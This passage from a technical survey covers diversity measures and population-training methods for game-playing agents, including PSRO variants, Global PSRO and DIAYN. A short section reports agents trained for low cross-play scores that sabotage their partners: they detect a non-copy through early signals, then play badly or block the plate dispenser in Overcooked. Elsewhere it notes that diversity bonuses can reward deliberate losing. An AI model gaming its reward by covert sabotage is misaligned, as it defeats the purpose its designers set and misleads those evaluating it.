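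Even an exact occupancy doesn't show how similar two states are. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent walking from the top left corner of a small grid to the bottom right. One policy follows the upper edge, a second also tends to stay near that edge, and a third takes an entirely different route. Most people would consider the second policy closer to the first than the third is. But neither shares any squares with the first, so a measure based only on overlap puts both at the same distance from it.

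Action-based measures did no better on the same grid. Two policies that both moved along the diagonal took different actions on the way, and one measure put them further apart (1/2) than a diagonal route and a route along the edge (1/8). Fu and colleagues' remedy is to pair up the states that two policies visit and average the distance between them:

*D*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>) = average over pairs (*s*, *s*′) of *g*(*d*(*s*, *s*′)),

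where *d* is a distance between states and *g* is an increasing function that rescales it. One version, the earth mover's distance, gave 5.7 for the two diagonal routes and 11.3 for the diagonal and the edge, which agrees with human intuition.

This works on a grid because distance has an obvious meaning there. In other games, a person has to choose *d*, and that choice determines which differences count. Zahavy and colleagues' chess measure, for example, compares the squares that pieces occupy. On such a measure, two positions that differ only in whether a pawn has moved one square are almost the same, but that move may determine whether the king can escape checkmate.

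### Comparing results against opponents

Response measures avoid these choices by comparing policies only by their results, rather than how they play. Each policy gets a payoff vector, which lists its average score against each opponent in a fixed group. If the opponents are always-rock and always-paper, rock's vector is (0, −1), paper's is (1, 0) and scissors' is (−1, 1).

A player who mixes policies gets the corresponding mixture of their vectors. Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all vectors that a population can produce by mixing its gamescape. For rock and paper, the gamescape is the line segment between (0, −1) and (1, 0). Adding scissors turns it into a triangle. Adding a second rock leaves it unchanged, as does adding any other policy whose results match a mixture of existing policies. If one rating per policy is enough to explain every result, all the vectors lie on one line,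 however many policies there are.

Balduzzi and colleagues also wanted to exclude agents that merely "lose in new and surprising ways". Their effective diversity is

*d* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub> max(*φ*(*i*, *j*), 0),

where *φ*(*i*, *j*) is the advantage of *i* over *j*, and *p* is the equilibrium mixture when players may only choose members of the population. If there are several equilibria, *p* is the most even one. The formula adds up how strongly the members of the equilibrium beat one another, and policies outside the equilibrium count for nothing.

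In a population of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the effective diversity is 0. If scissors is added, the equilibrium is to play each throw with probability 1/3. Each of the nine match-ups then has probability 1/9, and three of them are wins by 1 point, so the effective diversity is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second rock doesn't change this, because the two rocks split the 1/3 probability that the single rock had.

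The measure also distinguishes between the two disc-game trios. Effective diversity is 0.29 for the trio on the edge of the disc and 0.003 for the trio a tenth as far from the centre.

However, a population can lose all its effective diversity even as it improves. If it contains rock, paper and scissors, and we add a policy that beats all three, the equilibrium consists of the new policy alone and the score falls from 1/3 to 0. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) object in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* that weak agents deserve some credit too, since they may handle an unusual task well or serve as stepping stones to stronger policies.

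### Expected cardinality, and what happens when you copy a policy

Perez Nieves and colleagues proposed a diversity measure that takes every member of the population into account. It uses a determinantal point process, which draws a random subset of the population and is unlikely to include policies with similar payoff vectors together. The diversity score, called the expected cardinality, is the average number of policies drawn.

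Let *M* be the table of results between the population's members, so that each row is a payoff vector. The table *L* = *MM*<sup>T</sup> contains the product of every pair of rows. The chance of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of *L* that belongs to it, which is the squared volume of the box whose edges are those payoff vectors. If two of the vectors are identical, the box is flat and the chance is 0. The average size of the subset is

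Diversity = Tr(*I* − (*L* + *I*)<sup>−1</sup>),

where *I* is the identity matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

For small populations it is easier to list the subsets. The table lists them for a population of rock and paper, and for the same population with a second rock.

| Subset drawn | Weight with one rock | Weight with two rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | 2 |
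| Paper | 1 | 2 |
| One rock and paper | 1 | 4 |
| Two rocks, with or without paper | – | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 9 |

With one rock and one paper, the average size is (1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. With two rocks and one paper, it is (2 + 2 + 2 × 4)/9 = 1.33. With rock, paper and scissors, it is 1.5. Adding a second rock, which only copies a policy the population already has, therefore raises the average size two-thirds as much as adding scissors.

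The score rises partly because the table of results grows. Paper now has two rocks to beat, so its payoff vector is longer. But even against a fixed group of rock, paper and scissors, adding the copy of rock raises the score from 1.25 to 1.38. Although the process never draws both rocks, having two makes it more likely to draw one.

Perez Nieves and colleagues say their measure handles duplicates well because it still gives a sensible number when the determinant of the whole table is 0. They also point out that when a player who throws rock 98% of the time joins one who throws it 99% of the time, their measure rises only a little, while a simpler measure, the rank of the table, rises by a full point. Both points are correct, but they don't show that a copy adds nothing to the score.

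The scores also depend on the units of the payoffs, because the formula above uses raw payoffs. If a win counts as 10 points instead of 1, the three populations score almost the same (1.98, 1.99 and 1.99). Rescaling each payoff vector to length 1 removes this dependence, but the scores are then 1, 1.17 and 1.2, so adding the copy raises the score almost as much as adding scissors.

### Combining behaviour and results

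Liu and colleagues argue that a measure should cover both behaviour and results. Their response score for a new policy is the squared distance between its payoff vector **a** and the nearest point of the existing gamescape:

Div<sub>response</sub> = min<sub>*β*</sub> ‖*A*<sup>T</sup>*β* − **a**‖²,

where *A* is the table of existing payoff vectors and *β* ranges over all mixtures of them. Their behavioural score is the divergence between the occupancy that the new policy would produce and the one that the current equilibrium mixture produces. The training goal is to maximise the policy's reward, plus *λ*<sub>1</sub> times the behavioural score, plus *λ*<sub>2</sub> times the response score.

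For a population of rock and paper facing the same two throws, the response score is rightly 0 for a second rock and 4.5 for scissors. But the behavioural score compares the new policy only with the equilibrium mixture, which here is all paper. Rock and paper never make the same throw, so a second rock gets the highest possible behavioural score. The combined measure therefore rewards a copy, by an amount that depends on *λ*<sub>1</sub>, which the researcher has to set.

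### Does a larger gamescape make a population stronger?

Researchers who use these measures in competitive games usually want variety because they expect it to make a population harder to exploit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that enlarging the gamescape does not necessarily achieve this.

One way to judge a population is by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can reach. The opponent may use any strategy in the game, including ones the population has never faced. If a population contains only rock and paper and plays rock with probability *r*, an opponent gains *r* by playing paper and 1 − 2*r* by playing scissors. The larger of these gains is smallest when *r* = 1/3, so the population exploitability is 1/3. Adding scissors reduces it to 0, while adding a second rock leaves it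 at 1/3 because no new mixture becomes possible.

We can add a pointless option to the game, which is to resign at once. Resigning loses 1 point to any throw and ties with another resignation. The table compares four measures on four populations.

| Population | Average difference in actions | Expected cardinality | Effective diversity | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
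| Rock, rock, paper | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, resign | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0 |

Adding resigning to rock and paper gives the same expected cardinality as adding scissors. It also enlarges the gamescape from a segment to a triangle, because no mixture of rock and paper loses to both rock and paper by a full point. But resigning is useless to the population, and any mixture that includes it is easier to exploit. Yao and colleagues also warn that enlarging the gamescape can encourage a player to lose deliberately. In practice, training also rewards winning, which discourages deliberate losses, but the diversity bonus encourages them.

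Yao and colleagues' counterexample shows that a population can also become stronger without its gamescape growing. They give one player three extra throws called super-rock, super-paper and super-scissors. Each works like its ordinary version but also beats that version. This player's population contains scissors, super-rock and super-paper, and the opponent's contains rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two.

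Super-scissors loses to rock and beats paper, exactly as scissors does. Its advantage appears only against an opponent who plays scissors, and the table of results contains no such opponent, so adding super-scissors leaves the gamescape unchanged. It still lowers the population exploitability from 0.40 to 0.33. A policy that plays rock half the time and super-rock the other half enlarges the gamescape, since it scores 1/2 against rock and −1 against paper. But it never does better than super-rock alone, and adding it leaves the population exploitability at 0.40.

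Yao and colleagues compare the policies themselves instead of their results, so their measure doesn't depend on the choice of opponents. They define the policy hull as the set of all mixtures of a population's members, and measure a new policy's diversity by its distance from the nearest policy in the hull. A population whose hull contains another's is never more exploitable than the other, which isn't guaranteed when one gamescape contains another. Super-scissors lies outside the hull, so it counts as diverse under this measure.

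The guarantee doesn't ensure that a new strategy lowers exploitability. Resigning also lies outside the hull of rock and paper, so adding it enlarges the hull, but the exploitability stays at 1/3. The half-and-half policy in the counterexample lies outside the hull too, so we can't choose between the two candidates just by checking whether each one enlarges the hull. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach and estimates the population exploitability that each candidate would produce.

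Population exploitability is the right measure for someone who wants to be hard to beat, but it doesn't really measure variety. A single perfect chess policy has a population exploitability of 0, and adding new styles can't improve on that. As with ordinary exploitability, researchers can only estimate it in large games by using trained attackers, which may miss a weakness.

### When players have to work together

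In a cooperative game, the important question is whether players with different habits can work together. Researchers test this with cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) calls two policies' conventions compatible if they score at least as well together as they do with copies of themselves. In the corridor example, keeping left and keeping right are incompatible conventions.

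The cross-play score ignores many trivial differences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that cooks in Overcooked can take many routes to do the same job. A measure such as TrajeDi counts these routes as diverse because they produce different trajectories. But a partner may not care which route a cook takes, and if so, the cross-play score stays high.

However, a low cross-play score doesn't prove that two policies have different conventions, because one of them may just be bad at the game. A policy can also learn to sabotage the game if training rewards it for scoring badly with other policies. It can use its first few moves as a signal, detect from the reply that its partner is not a copy of itself, and then play badly on purpose.

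*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that sabotage can make strategies in Overcooked seem incompatible. In a small kitchen, agents trained for low cross-play scores by two methods, including CoMeDi, stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish any dishes. With a training method designed to prevent sabotage, the cross-play scores were high, which suggests that this kitchen allows very little real variety.

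A high cross-play score can be misleading too. One cook may always fetch onions while another always serves the soup. They would work well together because they do different things, yet a measure based on incompatibility would count them as similar.

### Asking a language model

People usually describe strategies in words, such as "she fetches the onions and leaves the rest to me", and pay little attention to individual steps. In October 2026, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues presented *PopGen* (2026), a method that tries to measure differences at this level. A large language model, a program trained to produce text, writes descriptions of ways to play. A second model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity of *K* descriptions is the average distance between their embeddings:

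*D* = 2/(*K*(*K* − 1)) Σ<sub>*k*<*l*</sub> √(2(1 − *e*<sub>*k*</sub>·*e*<sub>*l*</sub>)).

Each embedding has length 1, so the distance is 0 for identical embeddings and at most 2.

Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense also scores well on this measure, so they had a language model rate every description for realism, relevance and specificity, for a total score out of 15. In sets of 30 descriptions, writing each one independently gave the best quality (14.45) but a diversity of only 0.446. *PopGen*, which generates many candidates and then selects the best, reached a diversity of 0.728 with a quality of 12.74. An earlier method, SemDiv, writes each description after reading all the previous ones. *PopGen*'s descriptions were 30% more diverse than SemDiv's and about 6% lower in quality.

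These figures apply to the descriptions, not the play. A language model writes a program to play the game according to each description. Another model, which can interpret images, then watches the program play and judges whether it behaves as described. On average, the programs did so in 66% of the games. SemDiv's approach, in which the language model writes a reward and reinforcement learning trains a player to maximise it, reached 43%. So even with the better method, the diversity figures include behaviour that was missing from about a third of the games.

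There are other reasons for caution. Two descriptions of the same strategy can be some distance apart just because they use different words. Because the score is an average, a few very unusual descriptions can still raise it for an otherwise repetitive set. Teiletche and colleagues also used models from one family, Google's Gemini, to write the descriptions, measure their diversity, rate their quality and check the play. If those models miss a distinction that matters to human players, none of these steps is likely to reveal it.

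### Rare situations

Two policies can differ often in ways that don't matter, as with the idle footballer, or differ only in the one situation that does. Suppose two Go programs choose the same move in 9,999 of every 10,000 positions, and the remaining position is a trap that only one of them falls into. Their Hamming distance is 0.0001, and their occupancies are almost identical. So are their results against ordinary opponents, who rarely reach the trap. But an opponent who knows about the trap can steer every game there and always beat the program that falls for it.

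Giving more weight to important positions, where the choice of move changes the expected result a lot, would help if we could identify them. We could use a program's own estimates of its chances, but a program usually falls into a trap because those estimates are wrong there. Adding an opponent that exploits the trap to the table of results would also reveal the difference, but we would have to find the trap before we could find that opponent.

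## How is a population of strategies built up by training?

Most methods for growing a population in competitive games are versions of Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2017. An oracle is a procedure that returns a best response. In a large game, the oracle is a reinforcement learning run, so the response it returns is only approximately the best. PSRO repeats four steps.

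1. Play the population's members against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only decision is which member to use. Solve this game for a mixture of members, usually its equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy to score as well as possible against an opponent who draws a member from that mixture before every game.
4. Add the new policy to the population and go back to step 1. Stop if training finds nothing that beats the mixture.

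The final product is the last mixture. To play a game with it, a program draws one member at random and uses that member for the whole game.

### Starting from rock alone

Suppose the population starts with only rock. The table has one entry, the equilibrium is all rock, and the best response is paper. In the second round, the small game contains rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is all paper and the best response is scissors. In the third round, the small game contains all three throws, and the equilibrium is to play each equally often. No throw gains anything against that mixture, so the process stops.

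| Round | Population | Mixture | Best response | Mixture's exploitability | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | All rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Equal | None | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ in round 2. The population could already produce a mixture that loses only 1/3 of a point, but PSRO chooses its mixture using only games between rock and paper, in which always playing paper never loses. PSRO's mixture can also get worse as the population improves. If scissors won 2 points against paper instead of 1, the mixture's exploitability would rise from 1 to 2 in round 2, while the population exploitability would fall from 1 to 1/2. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend tracking population exploitability, which can never rise when PSRO adds a policy.

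A best response's advantage over the population's mixture provably reaches 0 eventually if the game has finitely many strategies and the best responses are exact. The mixture is an equilibrium of the game restricted to the current population, so no existing member beats it. Any strategy that does beat it must therefore be new, and there are only finitely many to add. The guarantee is weaker with reinforcement learning because a training run can miss an improvement that exists.

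### The choice of mixture

Perez Nieves and colleagues explain that several older methods differ from PSRO mainly in step 2. If the mixture contains only the newest member, the procedure is self-play. If every member gets equal weight, it is close to fictitious play, which dates from 1951. If the mixture is the equilibrium and the best responses are exact, it is the double oracle method of 2003.

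In the earlier game where D beats A, B and C, which beat each other in a cycle, self-play could go round the cycle forever. PSRO with an equilibrium mixture can't, because once A, B and C are all in the population, the mixture weights them equally and D is the only strategy that gains against it.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* introduced PSRO mainly to keep agents that learn side by side from becoming too dependent on each other's habits, rather than to produce variety for its own sake. Training against mixtures of policies reduced this problem considerably in cooperative games where players see only part of the situation. The paper left a penalty for similar policies to future work.

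### Four attempts to add diversity

Plain PSRO produces some variety without an explicit diversity objective, since each new policy has to beat a mixture that no existing member beats. But an approximate oracle often returns a policy very similar to one already in the population. Perez Nieves and colleagues saw plain PSRO stall and keep finding the same strategies, which they attribute to this problem.

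Balduzzi and colleagues proposed the first of these variants, rectified Nash responses, in 2019. Each member with a positive probability in the equilibrium gets its own successor, which trains only against members that the original beats or ties with. Agents are meant to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, which spreads the population over different niches. In Colonel Blotto and a continuous version, differentiable Lotto, the method did better than responding to the equilibrium or to an equal mixture of all members.

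The method has a serious flaw, because it can miss the best strategy. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw, X, that beats each of the others by 2/5 of a point and is therefore the best throw. If the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock's successor trains against rock and scissors. Rock averages 1/2 against those two and X only 2/5, so training returns rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method never finds X. Plain PSRO does find it, because X gains 2/5 against the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, while the other throws gain nothing.

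The formula that Perez Nieves and colleagues give for the method counts each candidate's own losses as 0. Under that rule, X scores 2/5 and each of the other throws scores 1/3, so training would find X. Their claim that the method fails fits the version with fixed practice opponents instead.

Their own variant, from 2021, keeps a single best response and adds a bonus to its training goal:

average payoff against the mixture + *τ* × expected cardinality of the enlarged population,

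where *τ* sets the size of the bonus. In the four-throw game, adding another copy of rock, paper or scissors gives an expected cardinality of 1.67, and adding X gives 2.15, so the bonus favours X. This repairs the fault in rectified Nash responses, but it is no argument for the bonus over plain PSRO, which finds X anyway.

Several of these papers use a better test, the non-transitive mixture game. Seven bell-shaped hills stand at equal distances on a plane, and a strategy is a point on the plane. The height of each hill at that point determines how much weight the player puts on that hill. Some hills beat others in a cycle, and being high on any hill also helps, so a good population needs a player near the top of every hill. Plain PSRO and rectified Nash responses got stuck before covering all seven, while training with the determinantal bonus covered them all and brought exploitability almost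 to 0. It was also less exploitable than both in Blotto with 10 coins and three areas, which allows only 66 ways to divide the coins.

Liu and colleagues, also in 2021, rewarded differences in both behaviour and results. They found that the order of training matters, because a bonus for unusual results can push an untrained policy towards unusual ways of losing. They therefore trained first for payoff and new behaviour, then added the bonus for unusual results by changing how often the policy met each opponent.

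The results in the hills game show less benefit from diversity than the pictures of the players' final positions suggest. Pipeline PSRO, an earlier variant, trains several best responses in parallel and has no explicit bonus for diversity. The last column of the table shows how much the best available mixture of strategies lost to the strongest trained opponents.

| Method | Exploitability of the mixture | Loss of the best mixture |
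|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| Rectified Nash responses | 0.549 | 0.546 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Determinantal bonus | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| Pipeline PSRO with response bonus | 0.138 | 0.124 |
| Pipeline PSRO with behavioural bonus | 0.411 | 0.126 |
| Pipeline PSRO with both | 0.133 | 0.122 |

Pipeline PSRO accounts for nearly all of the improvement over plain PSRO, and adding both bonuses helps very little. With the behavioural bonus alone, the result is very poor in the first column but normal in the second. The strategies in that population were apparently as good as those in the others, but the equilibrium of the small game between them was a poor way to choose how to mix them.

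The combined method did better in 11-a-side Google Research Football. It had the largest average goal difference against the game's built-in teams and won about 60% of matches against the other PSRO methods. Liu and colleagues left out the determinantal bonus because its training procedure could not scale to a game of this size. They also tuned the weights of their own bonuses extensively, which probably improved their results.

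Yao and colleagues introduced PSD-PSRO in 2023, where PSD stands for Policy Space Diversity. It gives a new policy a bonus equal to its distance from the nearest mixture of existing policies. Finding that mixture exactly takes a lot of computation, so the program samples some mixtures and compares their action probabilities with the new policy's in the situations the new policy reaches. It uses the smallest average difference as the distance.

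Unlike the earlier variants, this bonus guarantees that the ideal new policy lies outside the mixtures of existing members whenever some outside strategy beats the opponent's equilibrium mixture. Such a strategy earns both a higher payoff and a bonus, while a mixture of existing members earns no bonus and can't beat the opponent's equilibrium mixture. If the ideal policy is a mixture of existing members, the population therefore already contains an equilibrium. As with plain PSRO, the guarantee holds only if training finds the ideal policy exactly.

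Yao and colleagues tested PSD-PSRO on Leduc poker, which has a deck of six cards, and on Goofspiel, in which players hold identical hands and secretly bid a card for each prize card, with the higher bid winning it. Every fixed plan in Goofspiel can be beaten by a simple counter-strategy. For example, with 13 cards each, a player who always bids the card equal to the prize loses 78 to 13 to an opponent who bids one rank higher each time and throws away the lowest card when the prize is the king. In the version with eight cards, PSD-PSRO won 58% of games against plain PSRO, 63% against Pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified Nash responses. Plain PSRO won 61% against rectified Nash responses, although it ranked below them in Blotto.

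Three of the four variants also share a benchmark, a table of results between 888 StarCraft II policies from AlphaStar's training. The determinantal bonus had the lowest exploitability in 2021, using fewer than 50 policies. The combined method then beat it, and PSD-PSRO beat both. The test involves no StarCraft training, because a strategy is a choice among the table's 888 rows. It measures how well a method searches a known table, which is much easier than discovering the rows by training.

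### What a large population costs

Each new member takes a full training run, and in plain PSRO each run can start only after the previous one finishes. The new member must then play all the others. A population of *n* policies has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 888 StarCraft policies have 393,828 pairs. At 1,000 games per pair, a complete table would take almost 394 million games.

Yao and colleagues measured how long each step takes in Leduc poker. Training the best responses, which every version of PSRO does, took 59.9% of the time. Filling in the table took 31.3%, and solving the small game took less than 1%. Calculating the diversity bonus took only 7.9%.

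Much of that training is repeated, because ordinary PSRO stores each player in a separate network that has to learn the same basic skills. In football, for example, every player has to learn to pass and shoot, whatever the team's tactics. *NeuPL* (2022), short for Neural Population Learning, describes a single network that holds the whole population. The network receives the situation in the game and a list of probabilities that specifies the mixture of opponents to respond to. In rock-paper-scissors, it would learn to return paper for the input "all rock" and scissors for "all paper".

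The mixture enters only at the network's last layer. All the policies share everything before it, including the part that interprets the situation and the memory of earlier events. The reasoning, based on the spinning-top picture, is that skills that help against every opponent should be shared, while decisions that depend on the opponent should stay separate so that learning one strategy doesn't damage another.

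NeuPL trains the network on the particular mixtures of opponents that define the population's members. A later version, Simplex-NeuPL, sometimes draws a mixture at random from all those the population can produce. According to the survey of self-play by Zhang and colleagues, this makes the network more robust, and the aim is a good response to any mixture, including mixtures of weak and strong opponents. Such a network is useful to a player who knows roughly whom they will face. However, the aim covers only opponents built from the population, so the network may not respond well to an opponent with a new style.

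### Choosing additions by their effect

All these methods decide what to add by evaluating the new policy. In July 2026, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang and colleagues (not the survey team) presented Global PSRO, which instead evaluates the population that would result from adding it. They first proved how badly the usual approach can perform.

One theorem about policy-space response oracles (PSRO) covers every rule that picks the mixture of current members to train against using only the results between those members. Picking the equilibrium mixture and weighting all members equally are both such rules. For any such rule, any starting strategy and any number *N*, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with *N* strategies on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. This holds even if every best response is exact.

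For example, suppose a game has 100 strategies, and each of the first 99 beats the one just before it by 1 point and all earlier ones by 0.1. Strategy 100 beats every other strategy by 0.8, so always playing it is the equilibrium. PSRO starts with strategy 1. The best response is strategy 2, which wins by 1 point, while strategy 100 would win by only 0.8. The equilibrium of the game restricted to strategies 1 and 2 is to always play strategy 2. The best response to that is strategy 3, and so on, so PSRO reaches strategy 100 only on its 99th addition. The population exploitability drops to 0.8 when strategy 2 is added and stays there through the next 97 additions, although each new policy beats the mixture it trained against by 1 point.

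Two additions to the population would have been enough. Against an opponent that plays strategies 1 and 2 equally often, strategy 2 scores 0.5, strategy 3 scores 0.55 and strategy 100 scores 0.8. Strategy 100 is the best response to any mixture of the two that plays strategy 1 between 23% and 79% of the time. However, the table of results between strategies 1 and 2 gives no reason to try such a mixture.

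The proof works for any rule because the game is constructed to defeat that rule. Each time the rule chooses a mixture, the construction adds a strategy that is the best response to it, was not the best response to any earlier mixture, and beats all the strategies so far. The last strategy in the resulting sequence is the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues also proved that some of these games have short cuts like the one above. If the equilibrium uses *S* strategies, a rule with access to the whole game could finish in at most *S* + 2 additions.

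No one knows the whole game in practice, but a trained attacker can supply some of the missing information. Anytime PSRO (2022) uses such an attacker to find the mixture of strategies hardest to exploit, then trains a response to it. This method would be enough to solve the ladder. Global PSRO goes further by comparing several possible additions to the population in each round.

1. It forms 16 mixtures of the current members. One is the equilibrium of the small game, and the other 15 are random.
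2. A single network, which receives the mixture as an input as in NeuPL, learns a response to each. This gives 16 candidates.
3. For each candidate, the program imagines adding it and estimates the population exploitability that would result. It repeatedly adjusts the mixture to lose less while a second shared network learns to attack it.
4. The program adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the attacker that it trained in estimating it.

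An estimate can be low just because the attacker was poor. This is most suspicious if the best mixture hardly uses the candidate, since the population then hasn't really changed. Global PSRO therefore corrects each estimate to

*E*<sub>*k*</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)(*E*<sub>old</sub> − *A*<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *E*<sub>*k*</sub> is the raw estimate for candidate *k*, *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the candidate's share of the mixture, *E*<sub>old</sub> is the estimate for the population before any addition, and *A*<sub>*k*</sub> is what candidate *k*'s attacker wins against the old mixture. If the attacker does badly there too, the second term is large and the candidate drops down the ranking.

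For some of the games built to defeat ordinary PSRO, Zhang and colleagues showed that the expected number of additions is at most

2 + 2*S*/(1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*K*−1</sup>),

where *K* is the number of mixtures per round and *c* depends on how easily random mixtures reveal the missing strategies. If the equilibrium is a single strategy and *K* is large, this is about four additions, however many strategies the game has. They have no such bound for games in general.

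The largest experiment used Goofspiel with all 13 cards. Each method trained for the same number of steps of play, and Global PSRO's total included the steps it used to estimate exploitability. The table gives the population exploitability at three points for some of the methods. Most methods were tested with several rules for choosing the mixture, including α-Rank, which weights policies by how long they would survive in a simulated evolution.

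| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL, α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSD-PSRO, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| PSD-PSRO, equilibrium | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |

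By the end of training, Global PSRO's exploitability was less than a third of PSD-PSRO's best figure. Halfway through, it was already lower than every other method's final result. NeuPL led at the start, as one would expect if sharing a network saves time on basic skills. Global PSRO also uses a shared network, so sharing can't explain its later lead over NeuPL.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the selection step matters most. In four smaller games, performance fell most when the method chose among the 16 candidates at random or considered only the response to the equilibrium. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only a little, so the estimates were already good enough for choosing candidates.

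Global PSRO also had lower population exploitability than the alternatives in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and five-card Goofspiel, but in Kuhn poker, plain PSRO with the equilibrium sometimes did slightly better. Kuhn poker is so small that the table soon covers most of the game, leaving little for an attacker to reveal.

These comparisons rest on four runs per method, and the 13-card figures are estimates from trained attackers. PSD-PSRO may also have been at a disadvantage in Leduc poker. Zhang and colleagues gave its bonus a weight of 0.1, the value in Yao and colleagues' main experiments, although 0.5 had worked better in Yao and colleagues' own tests. The gap in 13-card Goofspiel is large enough that different settings seem unlikely to close it, but nobody has checked.

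### When the bonus works against winning

A diversity bonus changes the objective used to train the new policy. Suppose one candidate wins 0.6 points a game against the mixture and has a diversity score of 0.1, while another wins 0.3 and has a score of 0.5. With a bonus weight of *λ*, the second candidate scores higher overall when 0.3 + 0.5*λ* > 0.6 + 0.1*λ*, or when *λ* is above 0.75. Whether favoring the second is a mistake depends on what the population lacks, which the formula does not take into account.

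*Conflux-PSRO* (2024) argues that in all diversity methods, the bonus draws the best response away from the highest reward even when the game doesn't call for more variety, so exploitability falls slowly until the population has explored a great deal. It proposes making better use of the variety that already exists. A routing policy chooses which existing member acts at each decision, and the chosen members keep training, so the new best response can combine one member's opening with another's endgame.

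The results for 13-card Goofspiel support the complaint about speed. After 19.2 million steps, PSD-PSRO was more exploitable than plain PSRO under all four rules for choosing the mixture. After 153.6 million steps, it was less exploitable under three of them, and clearly so under two. Under the fourth, the equilibrium, which is the most common choice, it stayed more exploitable throughout. The bonus seems to help only late in training, if at all, so comparing the methods at only one training length can make it look better or worse than it is.

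The weight given to the bonus matters as much as its form. Yao and colleagues trained PSD-PSRO with different weights in Leduc poker and the hills game.

| Bonus weight in Leduc poker | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

In poker, the best weight on the bonus cut exploitability by 40% compared with no bonus, while the largest weight made it worse than no bonus. In the hills game, the best weight was 2, which cut exploitability from 0.409 to 0.017, and even a weight of 50 cut it to 0.082. The hills game has seven separate places to stand, so it rewards exploration more than poker does. Yao and colleagues offer no method for finding the right weight in a new game except trying several.

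A version of Global PSRO may avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues trained each candidate with its own bonus weight, drawn at random between 0 and 0.1, so some candidates aimed almost purely at winning and others also aimed to be different. The program still chose among them by estimated population exploitability, so being different would not help a candidate get chosen unless it made the population harder to exploit.

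The diversity bonus helped most in Leduc poker, and its gains in the other games were smaller or inconsistent. This is probably the cleanest evidence on how much a diversity bonus helps to lower exploitability, because the selection step protects the population from the bonus's worst effects. When a program can already measure what each addition does for the population, also rewarding difference brings a modest benefit that varies from game to game. The bonus may have had little left to add because the 15 random mixtures already produce a range of candidates.

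### A full-size board game

Apart from football, the games in these experiments are small or artificial. *JiangJun* combined PSRO with the kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses and applied it to Xiangqi, a complete board game about as complex as chess. The resulting program won 99.41% of its games against people on the messaging app WeChat.

This shows that PSRO can produce a strong player of a full-size game. It is weaker evidence that the population was necessary, since AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess and shogi by self-play alone, and the people on WeChat weren't trying to find a systematic weakness. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts only a small benefit from the population for a program with tree search. Testing this would require training a self-play program with the same search and computing budget, then training attackers against both programs.

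## Can a superhuman chess program play in several distinct ways?

Adding chess players to a population one at a time, each with its own full training run, would take a great deal of computation. In August 2023, Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AZ_db, a version of AlphaZero that trains ten players at once in a single network. They wanted to know whether the ten would play differently from one another, and whether as a team they would win more games and solve more puzzles than AlphaZero.

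### Learning skills without a task

AZ_db's network receives the position and a code that selects one of the ten players, so the same position can lead to ten different sets of move probabilities. A network trained only to win can ignore the code and play the same way for all ten players, so training must also encourage the players to differ.

One answer comes from research on skill discovery in simulated robots. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, described a method called DIAYN that rewards a program only for being recognisable. It draws a code *z* at random, and the policy acts with that code as an input. A second network then looks at the states *s* that the policy reaches and guesses the code. The policy's reward is

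log *q*(*z*|*s*) − log *p*(*z*),

where *q* is the probability that the second network gives to the correct code and *p* is the probability of drawing that code. With ten equally likely codes, the reward is 0 if the second network can only guess blindly, and log 10, or about 2.3, if it is certain of the right answer. The robots learned to walk and jump, among other skills. On several standard tasks, one of the skills solved the task even though the program had never received the task's reward.

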